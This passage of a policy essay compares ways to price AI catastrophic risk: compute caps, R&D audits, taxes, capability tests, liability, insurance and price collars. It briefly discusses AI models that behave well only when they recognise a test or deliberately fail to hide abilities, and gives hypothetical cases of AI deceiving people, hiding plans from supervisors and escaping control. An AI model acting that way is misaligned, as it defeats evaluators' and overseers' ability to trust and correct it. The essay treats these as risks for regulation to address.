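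At the fastest rate, the cap is ten times looser after 11 months. That is probably too pessimistic, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, while a training cap limits the compute used to make them. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, which don't loosen a cap stated in FLOP, although Roodman and Bye find that the price of compute has fallen far more slowly. Part may come from shrinking profit margins. The cost of getting a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and only 4.7-fold a year two years later, and they suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes it. Small, cheap models also often learn from the answers of larger ones, which isn't possible if the cap has stopped everyone from training the larger models.

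A legislature could write a schedule of falling caps into the law, but it would have to guess g. If it assumed g was 4 and the true value was 13, the cap would be more than ten times too high after two years.

Training compute also leaves out the compute spent at run time. A model that succeeds at a task once in ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 99 per cent chance in fifty. Repeated attempts help only when something can recognise a correct answer, which is easy for an attack on software because the attacker can see whether it worked. Reasoning models also use extra run-time compute to improve their results, but within a single answer. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do for someone with many chips.

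A cap on final training runs also leaves developers free to use the rest of their chips for experiments, which is how they find better methods. By shifting chips from large runs to research, the cap could speed up the discovery of methods that make it less effective.

### R&D compute

Limiting all R&D compute avoids that problem, because the limit also covers the search for new methods. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a way to do this in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would require each company to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else, including making models more capable.

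A company could easily call an ordinary experiment safety research. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make the company publish all the code and results from its safety share, with few exceptions, rather than ask auditors to judge the label. A better training method found there would go straight to the company's rivals. This is a clever deterrent, but if a company did find such a method, publishing it would spread knowledge that nobody could take back.

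Larsen and Dean, who also worked on that proposal, followed it with a more detailed one in November. In Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the audit works as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours, who ran it, and the code or model involved.
2. It converts different chips to a common unit, then uses AI classifiers and staff to separate work that improves capabilities from everything else.
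3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it classed as harmless.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In their illustration, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute to improve capabilities before the policy. They estimate that capping that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think a year most likely isn't enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to reach a more durable agreement. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

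The weakest step is sorting capabilities work from other work. Larsen and Dean count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, including work that also helps safety, and admit that they can't define this precisely. In the fuller web version, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with further measures. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using the legal limit of 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than allowed. Under the stricter August proposal, the possible error would be larger than the 5 per cent allowance.

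Even with perfect audits, limiting the share of compute used for capabilities research would not limit the total amount. A company that went from 66 to 15 per cent would cut the compute it uses for that research by a factor of 4.4. But if its total compute then grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li reported for AI chips as a whole, the research would return to its old size in about 19 months. Serving more customers would also bring in money for more chips. A share limit works partly like a price, because for every extra chip-hour of capabilities research, the company has to use nearly six chip-hours for something else. A regulator that wanted a true cap would have to fix the number of chip-hours and lower it as methods improved.

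R&D compute is still a better base for a tax or cap than final training runs, because it covers the work that drives progress and is harder to split into small pieces. But it is also harder to check. An inspector can estimate the size of one training run from outside the company, whereas measuring R&D compute requires someone to look at what is running on every chip the company uses.

### Tokens, chips, electricity and revenue

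Most of the taxes under discussion in Washington use simpler bases, and few are meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate turned to which tax to adopt before lawmakers had settled what they wanted to achieve. Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise on new data centres to help the workers and communities they affect. ITEP, a tax policy institute, lists fairer distribution, correcting specific harms and acquiring a public stake in AI companies as the main uses of the taxing power. Faivre and Cen include catastrophe among the costs that developers leave out of their decisions, but their most detailed designs deal with lost payroll taxes and the burdens of data centres.

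What to tax depends on the purpose of the tax, as token taxes show. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax to protect public revenue and living standards as machines replace workers. The tax would add a percentage, such as 10 per cent, to the bill for tokens at the final sale, and would exempt sales between businesses so as not to discourage investment. This design is sensible for that purpose, but it is nearly the opposite of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer that runs a million copies of an unreleased model to do its own research sells no tokens and so owes no tax.

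The tax would also be small compared with existing price changes. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the fall would offset a 10 per cent tax in two weeks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices across thousands of models and found that they roughly halved each year after adjusting for quality, which would offset the tax in seven weeks. But Zhu also found that the price of a *completed task* had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Buyers would therefore notice the tax more than the price per token suggests, though it still wouldn't apply to the developer's own research.

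Tokens aren't a natural unit either. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify one. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies by language and model, and companies can misreport how many tokens a model used because customers can't see them all. Irwin and colleagues propose having cloud providers audit the counts, and applying an average rate if that fails.

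Other bases are easier to measure but track the danger no better:

| Base | What the regulator would check | Why it is a poor guide to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Sales and customs records | The bill is the same whether a chip trains a frontier model, runs a hospital's software or stands idle |
| Chip-hours used | Logs at data centres | Safe and dangerous hours cost the same |
| Electricity | Utility meters | More efficient chips lower the bill without lowering the danger |
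| Revenue | Company accounts | A laboratory that only does research pays nothing |
| Profit | Tax returns | A developer can be at the frontier while making a loss |

The last row describes the present. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* notes that people use "compute tax" to mean either a tax on the stock of machines or a tax on the flow of their use. Once a company has bought its chips, a tax on the stock gives it no reason to prefer one use of them to another. Only a tax on use could do that, and only if the rate were higher for frontier research.

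Many economists object to either kind of tax because it would discourage investment. Brookings' *Future tax policy* prefers taxes on the services that AI provides to consumers, and ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) rejects a compute tax altogether. This is standard economic advice on raising revenue. But a regulator trying to slow frontier development would want to discourage some investment. For that purpose, the objection to a general compute tax would be that it also discourages a great deal of harmless computing.

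Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raised a more basic objection to a proposed tax on each request to a model. Governments collect taxes after the event, and an AI system that has escaped human control won't pay them. At best, a company renting it chips would cut it off for not paying. Mowshowitz added that the tax would fall on ordinary use, where each request does little harm, and might lead developers to build stronger models so that each request was worth the tax. A tax on training runs, with a rate that rose steeply with size, seemed preferable to him.

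This rules out a tax as an emergency brake. It is less of a problem for a tax meant to influence which systems companies build, because a company that expects a large bill for a training run may decide not to start it, before any danger arises. But the bill has to depend on the dangerous decision, which is possible with a charge on training but mostly not with a charge on sales.

Even a badly aimed tax could help indirectly by paying for regulators. In 2026 Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI standards and testing, up to $10 million, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends on computing. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger one in the Senate, and that tax authorities already know how to audit companies.

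### Measured capability

A regulator could instead limit what a model can do. Algorithmic progress and run-time compute don't undermine this kind of limit, because a test of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in real software gives the same result however the developer achieved that capability. Lifland and colleagues recommend that the US government learn to measure frontier models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, plus private tests that developers can't prepare for.

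The main drawback of taxing or capping capability is that companies would gain from low test scores. At present they want high scores, which attract customers and investors. A company could lower its score without lying, by giving the model poor tools or too little time, or by not looking for the best way to use it. An outside tester with full access could reduce this problem but would need to be nearly as skilled as the company.

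Test scores also rank models more reliably than they measure the distance between them. When Zhu removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in prices changed by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the original estimate of 0.73. This sensitivity matters more for setting a tax rate or legal limit, which depends on the level of capability, than for choosing a model, which requires only the ranking.

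A model may distort test results by behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 20 per cent of real situations but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. It would then do something dangerous in only 1 per cent of tests. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately failing. Developers can make tests more realistic, or check the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, but more capable models are likely to be better at distinguishing tests from real use. Capability tests would then be least reliable for the most advanced models, as METR's time horizons are. This problem hardly affects measurements of compute, because a chip uses the same power whether or not the model recognises a test.

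Another weakness of capability limits is that they can take effect too late. Unless testers examine a model at intervals during training, they can find out whether it exceeds the limit only after the developer has built it.

Several proposals therefore use capability to decide *when* to act and compute to decide *how much*. Lifland and colleagues would adjust their minimum shares as measured capability rose. The think tank IFP would set thresholds for the automation of AI research and encourage any company that crossed one to move resources from dangerous research to uses such as serving customers. felipecalerof combines limits on R&D compute with a tax on deployment that starts only at certain capabilities. An error in the capability test then makes the restriction start too early or too late, but companies can't change the amount they are allowed by doing badly on a weekly test.

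Lifland and colleagues also suggest a rule that needs no score. A company could use a model to automate its AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor would have to check a date and identify which work counts as AI research. The rule would slow the feedback from better AI to faster research, and give people nine months to discover whether a model was untrustworthy before it helped to build the next one. However, the danger of a nine-month-old model depends on how fast the field moves, and companies that keep training the same model would argue about when it was finished.

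### Estimated risk

Ideally, a tax or cap would apply to expected harm itself, which depends on a model's safeguards as well as its power. A company that made its model safer would then pay less tax or be allowed to do more under a cap. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime if a government could run it well. They point out that a limit on risk would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient. A compute cap gives them the opposite incentive, because they need to get as much as possible from each unit of compute.

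But two competent people can reach very different risk estimates for the same model. In the invented example at the start, a 1-in-5,000 chance of disaster would mean a charge of $2 billion, twice the expected profit, so the company wouldn't train the model. If an assessor put the chance at 1 in 50,000, the charge would be $200 million and the company would go ahead. At 1 in 500, it would be $20 billion. Disagreements of that size are common among people who study AI risk, and companies that could choose their assessor would prefer one who gave a low estimate.

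Experience can't show in time whether an estimate of existential risk is accurate. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per month. If the absence of disasters were the only evidence, it would take 25 years at a constant level of risk to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below that limit. Assessors would have to reason from near misses, tests and arguments about how a model works. Insurers do something similar for new kinds of risk, but they can correct their prices after the first few claims.

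The subjectivity also gives power to whoever makes the estimate. Lifland and colleagues warn that this kind of rule is less robust to a malicious or incompetent government, which could approve a friend's reckless system or block a rival's careful one, and justify either decision as a judgement about risk. The size of a data centre is much harder to misstate. At first, estimated risk may be more useful for setting broad categories, such as a higher tax rate or fewer permits for a developer with poor security, than a precise charge.

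### Counting companies instead of models

Each of these measures has to apply to something, and the individual model may be the wrong unit. Developers continually retrain models, make smaller versions, combine several and use some only in-house, so regulators applying a law model by model must keep deciding what counts as a separate model. European guidelines partly address this by treating a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from qualified as one. Risk also depends on features of the company that don't belong to any single model, such as whether thieves can steal the weights, whether staff can report a problem, and how much research the company hands over to AI.

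An entity-based rule applies to a company because of its size or activities and then covers everything it does. SB 53 partly does this. Its compute threshold identifies frontier developers, but those with revenue below $500 million face a less stringent transparency report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects small businesses, but it can miss dangerous companies. A laboratory with rich investors and no products could do the most advanced research in the world under the lighter rules. Total R&D compute would be a better trigger, and the audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would supply the figures. The law would also have to count subsidiaries and close partners together, or a company could stay under the threshold by splitting itself up.

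This approach works while frontier development needs such enormous resources that the dangerous companies are few and easy to identify. However, ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further laws. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. If a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train today and better methods cut that to a quarter each year, it will cost about $16 million in three years, which thousands of companies could afford.

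## Can liability or insurance put a price on catastrophe?

Liability puts a price on harm after it happens. A court makes whoever caused the damage pay for it, so a company has to forecast what it might owe before it decides what to build. This leaves the job of estimating each model's risk in advance to the developer, which usually knows the most about its own system. Under a tax on estimated risk, the regulator would have to do it.

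In principle, liability also avoids the correlation problem with a fixed tax. If a developer discovers that a valuable new model is more dangerous than expected, its expected liability rises too. But this works only if the developer expects to pay, which is hardest to ensure for the largest harms.

### Damages for what nearly happened

In the best-known proposal, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests two changes to tort law, which lets people sue for injuries that aren't breaches of contract.

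Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. American law already applies this rule to some activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under the usual negligence rule, a company can escape liability by following established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so Weil wants companies to have a reason to look for better methods or wait for them.

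The second change is punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, hides this from its supervisors, and 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, and each patient would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages.

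That award gives the company the right incentive only if this kind of failure was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil describes the fuller version in an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. It spreads the expected cost of a catastrophe over the cases in which victims can collect.

Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax and still thinks a tax suits the climate, where every ton emitted does the same harm but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular company. Weil thinks AI is different because two models of the same size can carry very different risks, and a victim can often tell which model caused the harm. A jury also decides after seeing how the system failed, so it has more evidence than a regulator setting a tax beforehand.

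The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can stop it.) Hanson would also use strict liability and compulsory insurance, but with a fixed formula for damages:

D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M and F. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include the system improving itself, deliberately deceiving people or fighting its owners for control, and the owners monitoring it negligently. If H and M are both $10 million and F is 3, a case with two signs costs $180 million and a case with all eight costs $131 billion.

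According to Weil, Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds the formula fairly arbitrary. Several of the signs are matters of degree, and there is no obvious reason to weight them equally. The damages Weil proposes depend on how much uncollectable risk the company took and how far preventing this kind of accident would also have prevented the catastrophe. These factors are more relevant but much harder to estimate.

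### What a near miss would have to cost

In the interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the loss would be $10 trillion, which nobody could collect. The expected cost is $1 billion. If related near misses have a 1 in 100 chance, each must carry $100 billion in punitive damages for the company to expect to pay that $1 billion. In general:

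punitive damages per near miss = (chance of catastrophe × loss) / chance of a near miss

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. The table shows what happens if that is also the most the company can lose.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed | What the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
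| 1 in 20 | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $20 million |

Near misses therefore need to be at least 500 times as common as catastrophes for the price to be right. Weil's example also includes a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At the same value per life, that chance of eight billion deaths adds $80 billion to the expected cost, even without counting future generations. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 100, the damages for each one would have to rise by $8 trillion.

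Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it might cause. In mid-2025, according to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion bill was unlikely to bankrupt them. It would probably have bankrupted most of the smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money from investors, but they would have had to do so just after a disaster. Both were growing quickly and can probably pay more now, though perhaps not $100 billion.

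A company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. A safeguard that reduced a disaster's damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would prevent $9 trillion in losses but save the company no money, because either amount would bankrupt it.

The limit also weakens one of Weil's arguments. Weil argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't err systematically in one direction, because only the expected bill matters. But suppose the right award is $20 billion, juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $30 billion, and the company has only $20 billion. The company then pays $15 billion on average, because bankruptcy reduces the $30 billion award to $20 billion but doesn't raise the $10 billion one.

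### Disasters without a warning

No one can sue after extinction, and near-miss damages get around this problem only if near misses come first. Hanson expects many near misses for every true catastrophe, because the worst case requires so much to go wrong at once. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being capable enough to do much harm. But a system that understood its position might wait to act until it was likely to succeed. Weil accepts that near-miss damages work badly if developers and insurers can be confident that no near miss will come first.

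Developers could also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. A patch that reduced the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would cut the expected bill by 90 per cent if the damages stayed at $100 billion. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* acknowledges this problem and proposes giving heavy weight to how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe, so that companies gain most from preventing the most closely related accidents.

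Proving causation is another obstacle. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, but they still have to show whose system hurt them. If they could do so in only a quarter of near misses, the damages in the example would have to rise to $400 billion. Some harms have no traceable cause. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system causes harm. No court would make Meta pay, even though it contributed to the harm.

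Some developers don't believe in the danger. A company that thinks near misses are 100 times less likely than they really are will expect to pay $10 million instead of $1 billion. Competition may favour such companies. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls this a winner's curse, because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk.

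### Making developers insure

Compulsory insurance is Weil's main answer both to developers who can't pay and to those who dismiss the risk. The required cover would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy the model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money. The regulator would set the amount of cover and the insurer would set the price, which the developer would have to pay whatever it believed about the risk. A LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability* suggests requiring $10 billion to $100 billion of cover for the most ambitious laboratories.

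Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else bears the loss. In a 2025 study, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examined when insurers' inspections, conditions and pricing more than make up for this. Trout found the most potential in rare catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. There is less potential with ordinary product faults, because customers already punish a careless company by leaving.

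The effect of an insurance mandate depends heavily on its details. Suppose the law required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Trout expects that insurers would exclude biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure if they could, and would learn about the other risks mainly by waiting for claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout prefers a rule for the few frontier developers that names the catastrophes to be insured, requires at least $2 billion of cover and bars developers from using their own subsidiaries as insurers.

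Insurers probably wouldn't offer this cover voluntarily. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and to offer little or no cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore have to either push developers into forming a mutual (an insurer they own together) or force insurers to pool their money. Trout prefers a mutual because it could borrow the developers' engineers and its members would all benefit from safety research.

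If an insurer sold $2 billion of cover at 10 per cent, the premium would be $200 million, but the cover would still be small next to the catastrophe. Because the insurer never pays more than $2 billion, a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance adds only $200,000 to its expected costs, whether the disaster kills a thousand people or a million. The rest of the premium would pay for smaller accidents, uncertainty and profit. The main benefit of the insurance would therefore have to come from the safety conditions the insurer imposed.

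The researchers Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one well enough to charge them different prices. Trout replies that a premium based on the size of a company's operations would still discourage excessive activity. That is true, but such a premium would work much like a tax on compute or revenue and would give a company little reason to make each model safer.

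### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act has required American nuclear utilities to carry insurance since 1957. Utilities had been unwilling to build reactors without affordable cover, so the law also limited their liability, directed all claims to them and provided government backing for larger losses. In return, insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those that do badly.

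Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was once in 20,000. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual accidents supported the insurers. But premiums also include profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have come closer partly because they overcharged.

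The nuclear industry also learned to police itself. Operators that belong to its mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's firing.

Trout's 2024 paper recommends a similar system for AI, with strict liability up to a limit. It argues that a limit far above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. But if deployment still carries a large risk that nobody pays for, doing less may be what society needs.

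Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators could write rules for the dangers that insurance didn't cover. Nobody could write such rules for an arbitrarily capable AI system, short of a ban, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Nuclear insurers never took on the risk of the worst reactor accidents, and their maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

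The record of other kinds of insurance is mixed. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers are quite good at pricing dangers they have recognised but fail badly on those they haven't thought of. People have thought of AI takeover, but the first AI catastrophe may be something they haven't thought of.

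Trout suggests that the government could cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk. For extinction, where nobody could make a claim, Trout recognises that the charge would be a Pigouvian tax. The government would then have to estimate each developer's risk in advance, which liability was supposed to avoid. It could instead charge everyone the same rate, as the American oil spill fund does with its fixed tax per barrel, but a careful company would then pay as much as a careless one.

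### Paying before deployment

Competition can make a company ignore even the harm it would itself suffer in a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and the first to deploy wins the whole prize V. Otherwise, both rivals suffer a loss R.

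payoff from going first = πV − (1 − π)R − I

payoff from going second = −(1 − π)R

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a company compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large R is.

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two rival companies $1 trillion. The companies will race for any prize above $11 billion. But the winner expects to gain only if the prize is above $122 billion, and the two companies together expect to gain only if it is above $233 billion. Between $11 billion and $122 billion, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", a company expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by letting its rival go first.

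A greater danger widens this region, and it can even speed up the race if each company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the example, a company that thinks its system is one percentage point safer expects to gain $10 billion by going first, because it avoids a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion loss. That covers the cost of deployment, so the company would go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

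Liability that depends on the final catastrophe changes none of this, because nobody would be left to collect. Tan proposes that a company put money into an independent account or a catastrophe bond before it deploys. Only the company that goes first can lose this money, so it doesn't cancel. With a deposit K, the prize needed to start the race becomes:

V = (I + (1 − π)K)/π

The deposit has to be twice R, or $2 trillion in the example, to delay deployment until the two companies would jointly gain from it. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much and recommends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent. A deposit of $20 billion raises the threshold from $11 billion to only $13 billion.

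The formula assumes that the company loses the deposit only if its system proves unsafe. But Tan's text describes a stricter rule, under which any company that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the deposit, even if nothing goes wrong. In the example, $200 billion would then be enough, since the loss would be certain. The deposit would be a fine for breaking a safety rule, and would work only if someone could certify that a system was safe.

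Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster, a "warning shot", won't stop the race unless it changes what companies stand to gain or lose. Weil's punitive damages are one way to change that, because they would fall only on the company responsible. Another is to share the prize. In the example, promising the loser 48 per cent of it would have the same effect as the $2 trillion deposit.

The result assumes that a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the company holds back. If holding back led the rival to do the same, it would prevent the disaster, and the size of the loss would matter again. Tan cites a RAND model of the period before a race begins, in which both sides can keep holding back if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

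### The law in late 2026

American courts have begun to treat AI systems as products. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to go ahead, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. California has barred defendants from blaming their AI's autonomy, though Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation* notes they can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it.

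Near-miss damages would require a larger change. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the victims' actual losses. The award in Weil's drug trial is 200 times those losses, and a $100 billion award for the same injuries would be 10,000 times as large as the losses. Weil thinks state courts can drop the malice requirement but prefers legislation, because companies need to know the rule before they deploy a system. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes, along with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses.

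Several narrower proposals are before Congress. The AI LEAD Act, announced in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), would classify AI systems as products. It would also allow strict liability claims against developers in federal court (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). A Senate discussion draft from March 2026 would require developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm and would override some state laws (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Senators from both parties have called for criminal as well as civil liability (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would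 make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated in August, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as mainly about transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. The incident reports could at least give courts and insurers the record of near misses they would need to work out damages or premiums.

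## Can a tax and a cap be combined?

When compute is more valuable than expected, a fixed tax lets companies use more of it, while a fixed cap only raises the price of permits. The best response is usually between the two, so economists have looked for rules that allow some increase in both use and price. The simplest is a cap with a promise to sell extra permits if their price gets too high. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence published a fuller version in 1976, and Weitzman proposed an alternative two years later.

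### Permits with a price on either side

Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, explain how the Roberts and Spence scheme works. The regulator issues a fixed number of licences, which companies can trade. A company that pollutes more than its licences allow pays a penalty on each extra unit, and one that pollutes less receives a smaller subsidy for each unused licence. Nobody will pay more than the penalty for a licence or sell one for less than the subsidy, so the market price stays between them. Economists now call this a price collar. The upper limit on its own is called a safety valve, and the lower limit is called a price floor.

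The following example shows how a collar can do better than either a tax or a cap. Suppose a company uses q units of compute. Its marginal private benefit is 200 − q plus a shock, and the marginal damage is 75 + q/4, both in millions of dollars per unit. Without a shock, the best amount of compute is 100 units. The shock is either +50, which raises the best amount to 140 units, or −50, which lowers it to 60.

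| Rule | Compute after +50 | Compute after −50 | Loss in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 units | 100 | 100 | $1,000 million |
| Tax of $100 million a unit | 150 | 50 | $62.5 million |
| Cap of 100, floor at 80, valve at 120 | 130 | 70 | $62.5 million |
| Cap of 100, floor at 90, valve at 110 | 140 | 60 | None |

The narrower collar is perfect only because there are two possible shocks and the regulator has two prices to set. With many possible shocks, two prices follow the damage line only roughly. Roberts and Spence therefore suggested issuing several kinds of licence at different prices, to follow the line more closely. But the regulator needs to know a lot about how companies' costs vary even to choose the best two prices. Kennedy and colleagues think complexity is why regulators rarely use the schemes that economists consider best, although simple stepped rates are common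 for water and electricity.

Weitzman's alternative gives each company a target, q\*, and a charge that rises as the company goes beyond it:

charge on one more unit = p\* + w(q − q\*)

If w is zero, this is an ordinary tax, and if w is infinite, it is a cap. For a single company, the best w is d, the slope of marginal damage. For n similar companies whose compute adds to the same total harm, Weitzman's result becomes

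w = d[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is again the correlation between any two companies' shocks. With five companies and unrelated shocks, w equals d. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 4.6 times as large, because all five tend to expand together. The similarity of frontier developers therefore moves the best combination towards a cap, and w rises further if AI tends to be more dangerous when it is more valuable.

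Kennedy and colleagues found that the Roberts and Spence scheme outperformed Weitzman's even with only two prices, because trading moves licences to the companies that value them most. But they left out industry-wide shocks, which are probably the main kind in AI.

### If disaster starts at 115

Suppose that compute is harmless up to 115 units and causes a disaster beyond that. After a shock of +50, the cap of 100 would push the permit price up to 150. With a valve at 120, the company buys 30 extra permits and uses 130 units, causing a disaster that the cap alone would have prevented. A valve at 140 would have kept the company to 110 units, but after a shock of +80 the company would still have used 140.

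A regulator can reduce this danger by selling extra permits only from a limited reserve. If it has ten to sell at 120, the company stops at 110 units and the permit price rises to 140. The reserve is in effect a second, slightly higher cap, which is safe only if it is also below the threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 105 and 145 units, selling the ten permits creates a 12.5 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 62.5 per cent under the unlimited valve.

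The floor works in the opposite direction. After a shock of −50, the permit price would fall to 50 without a floor, and a floor at 80 cuts the company's compute to 70 units. Since a floor can never raise activity above the cap, it is the half of a collar that suits a harm that jumps at a threshold. But the company gives up 30 units worth $1.95 billion, and if everyone knows that the threshold is at 115, this makes nobody safer. A floor is worth having when the regulator isn't sure where the threshold is and restraint costs little, or when compute also causes smaller harms that rise steadily.

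A regulator that auctions permits can enforce a price floor by refusing to sell below it. If it has given the permits away, it has to buy some back, which in this case would cost $2.4 billion.

### A valve for a badly chosen cap

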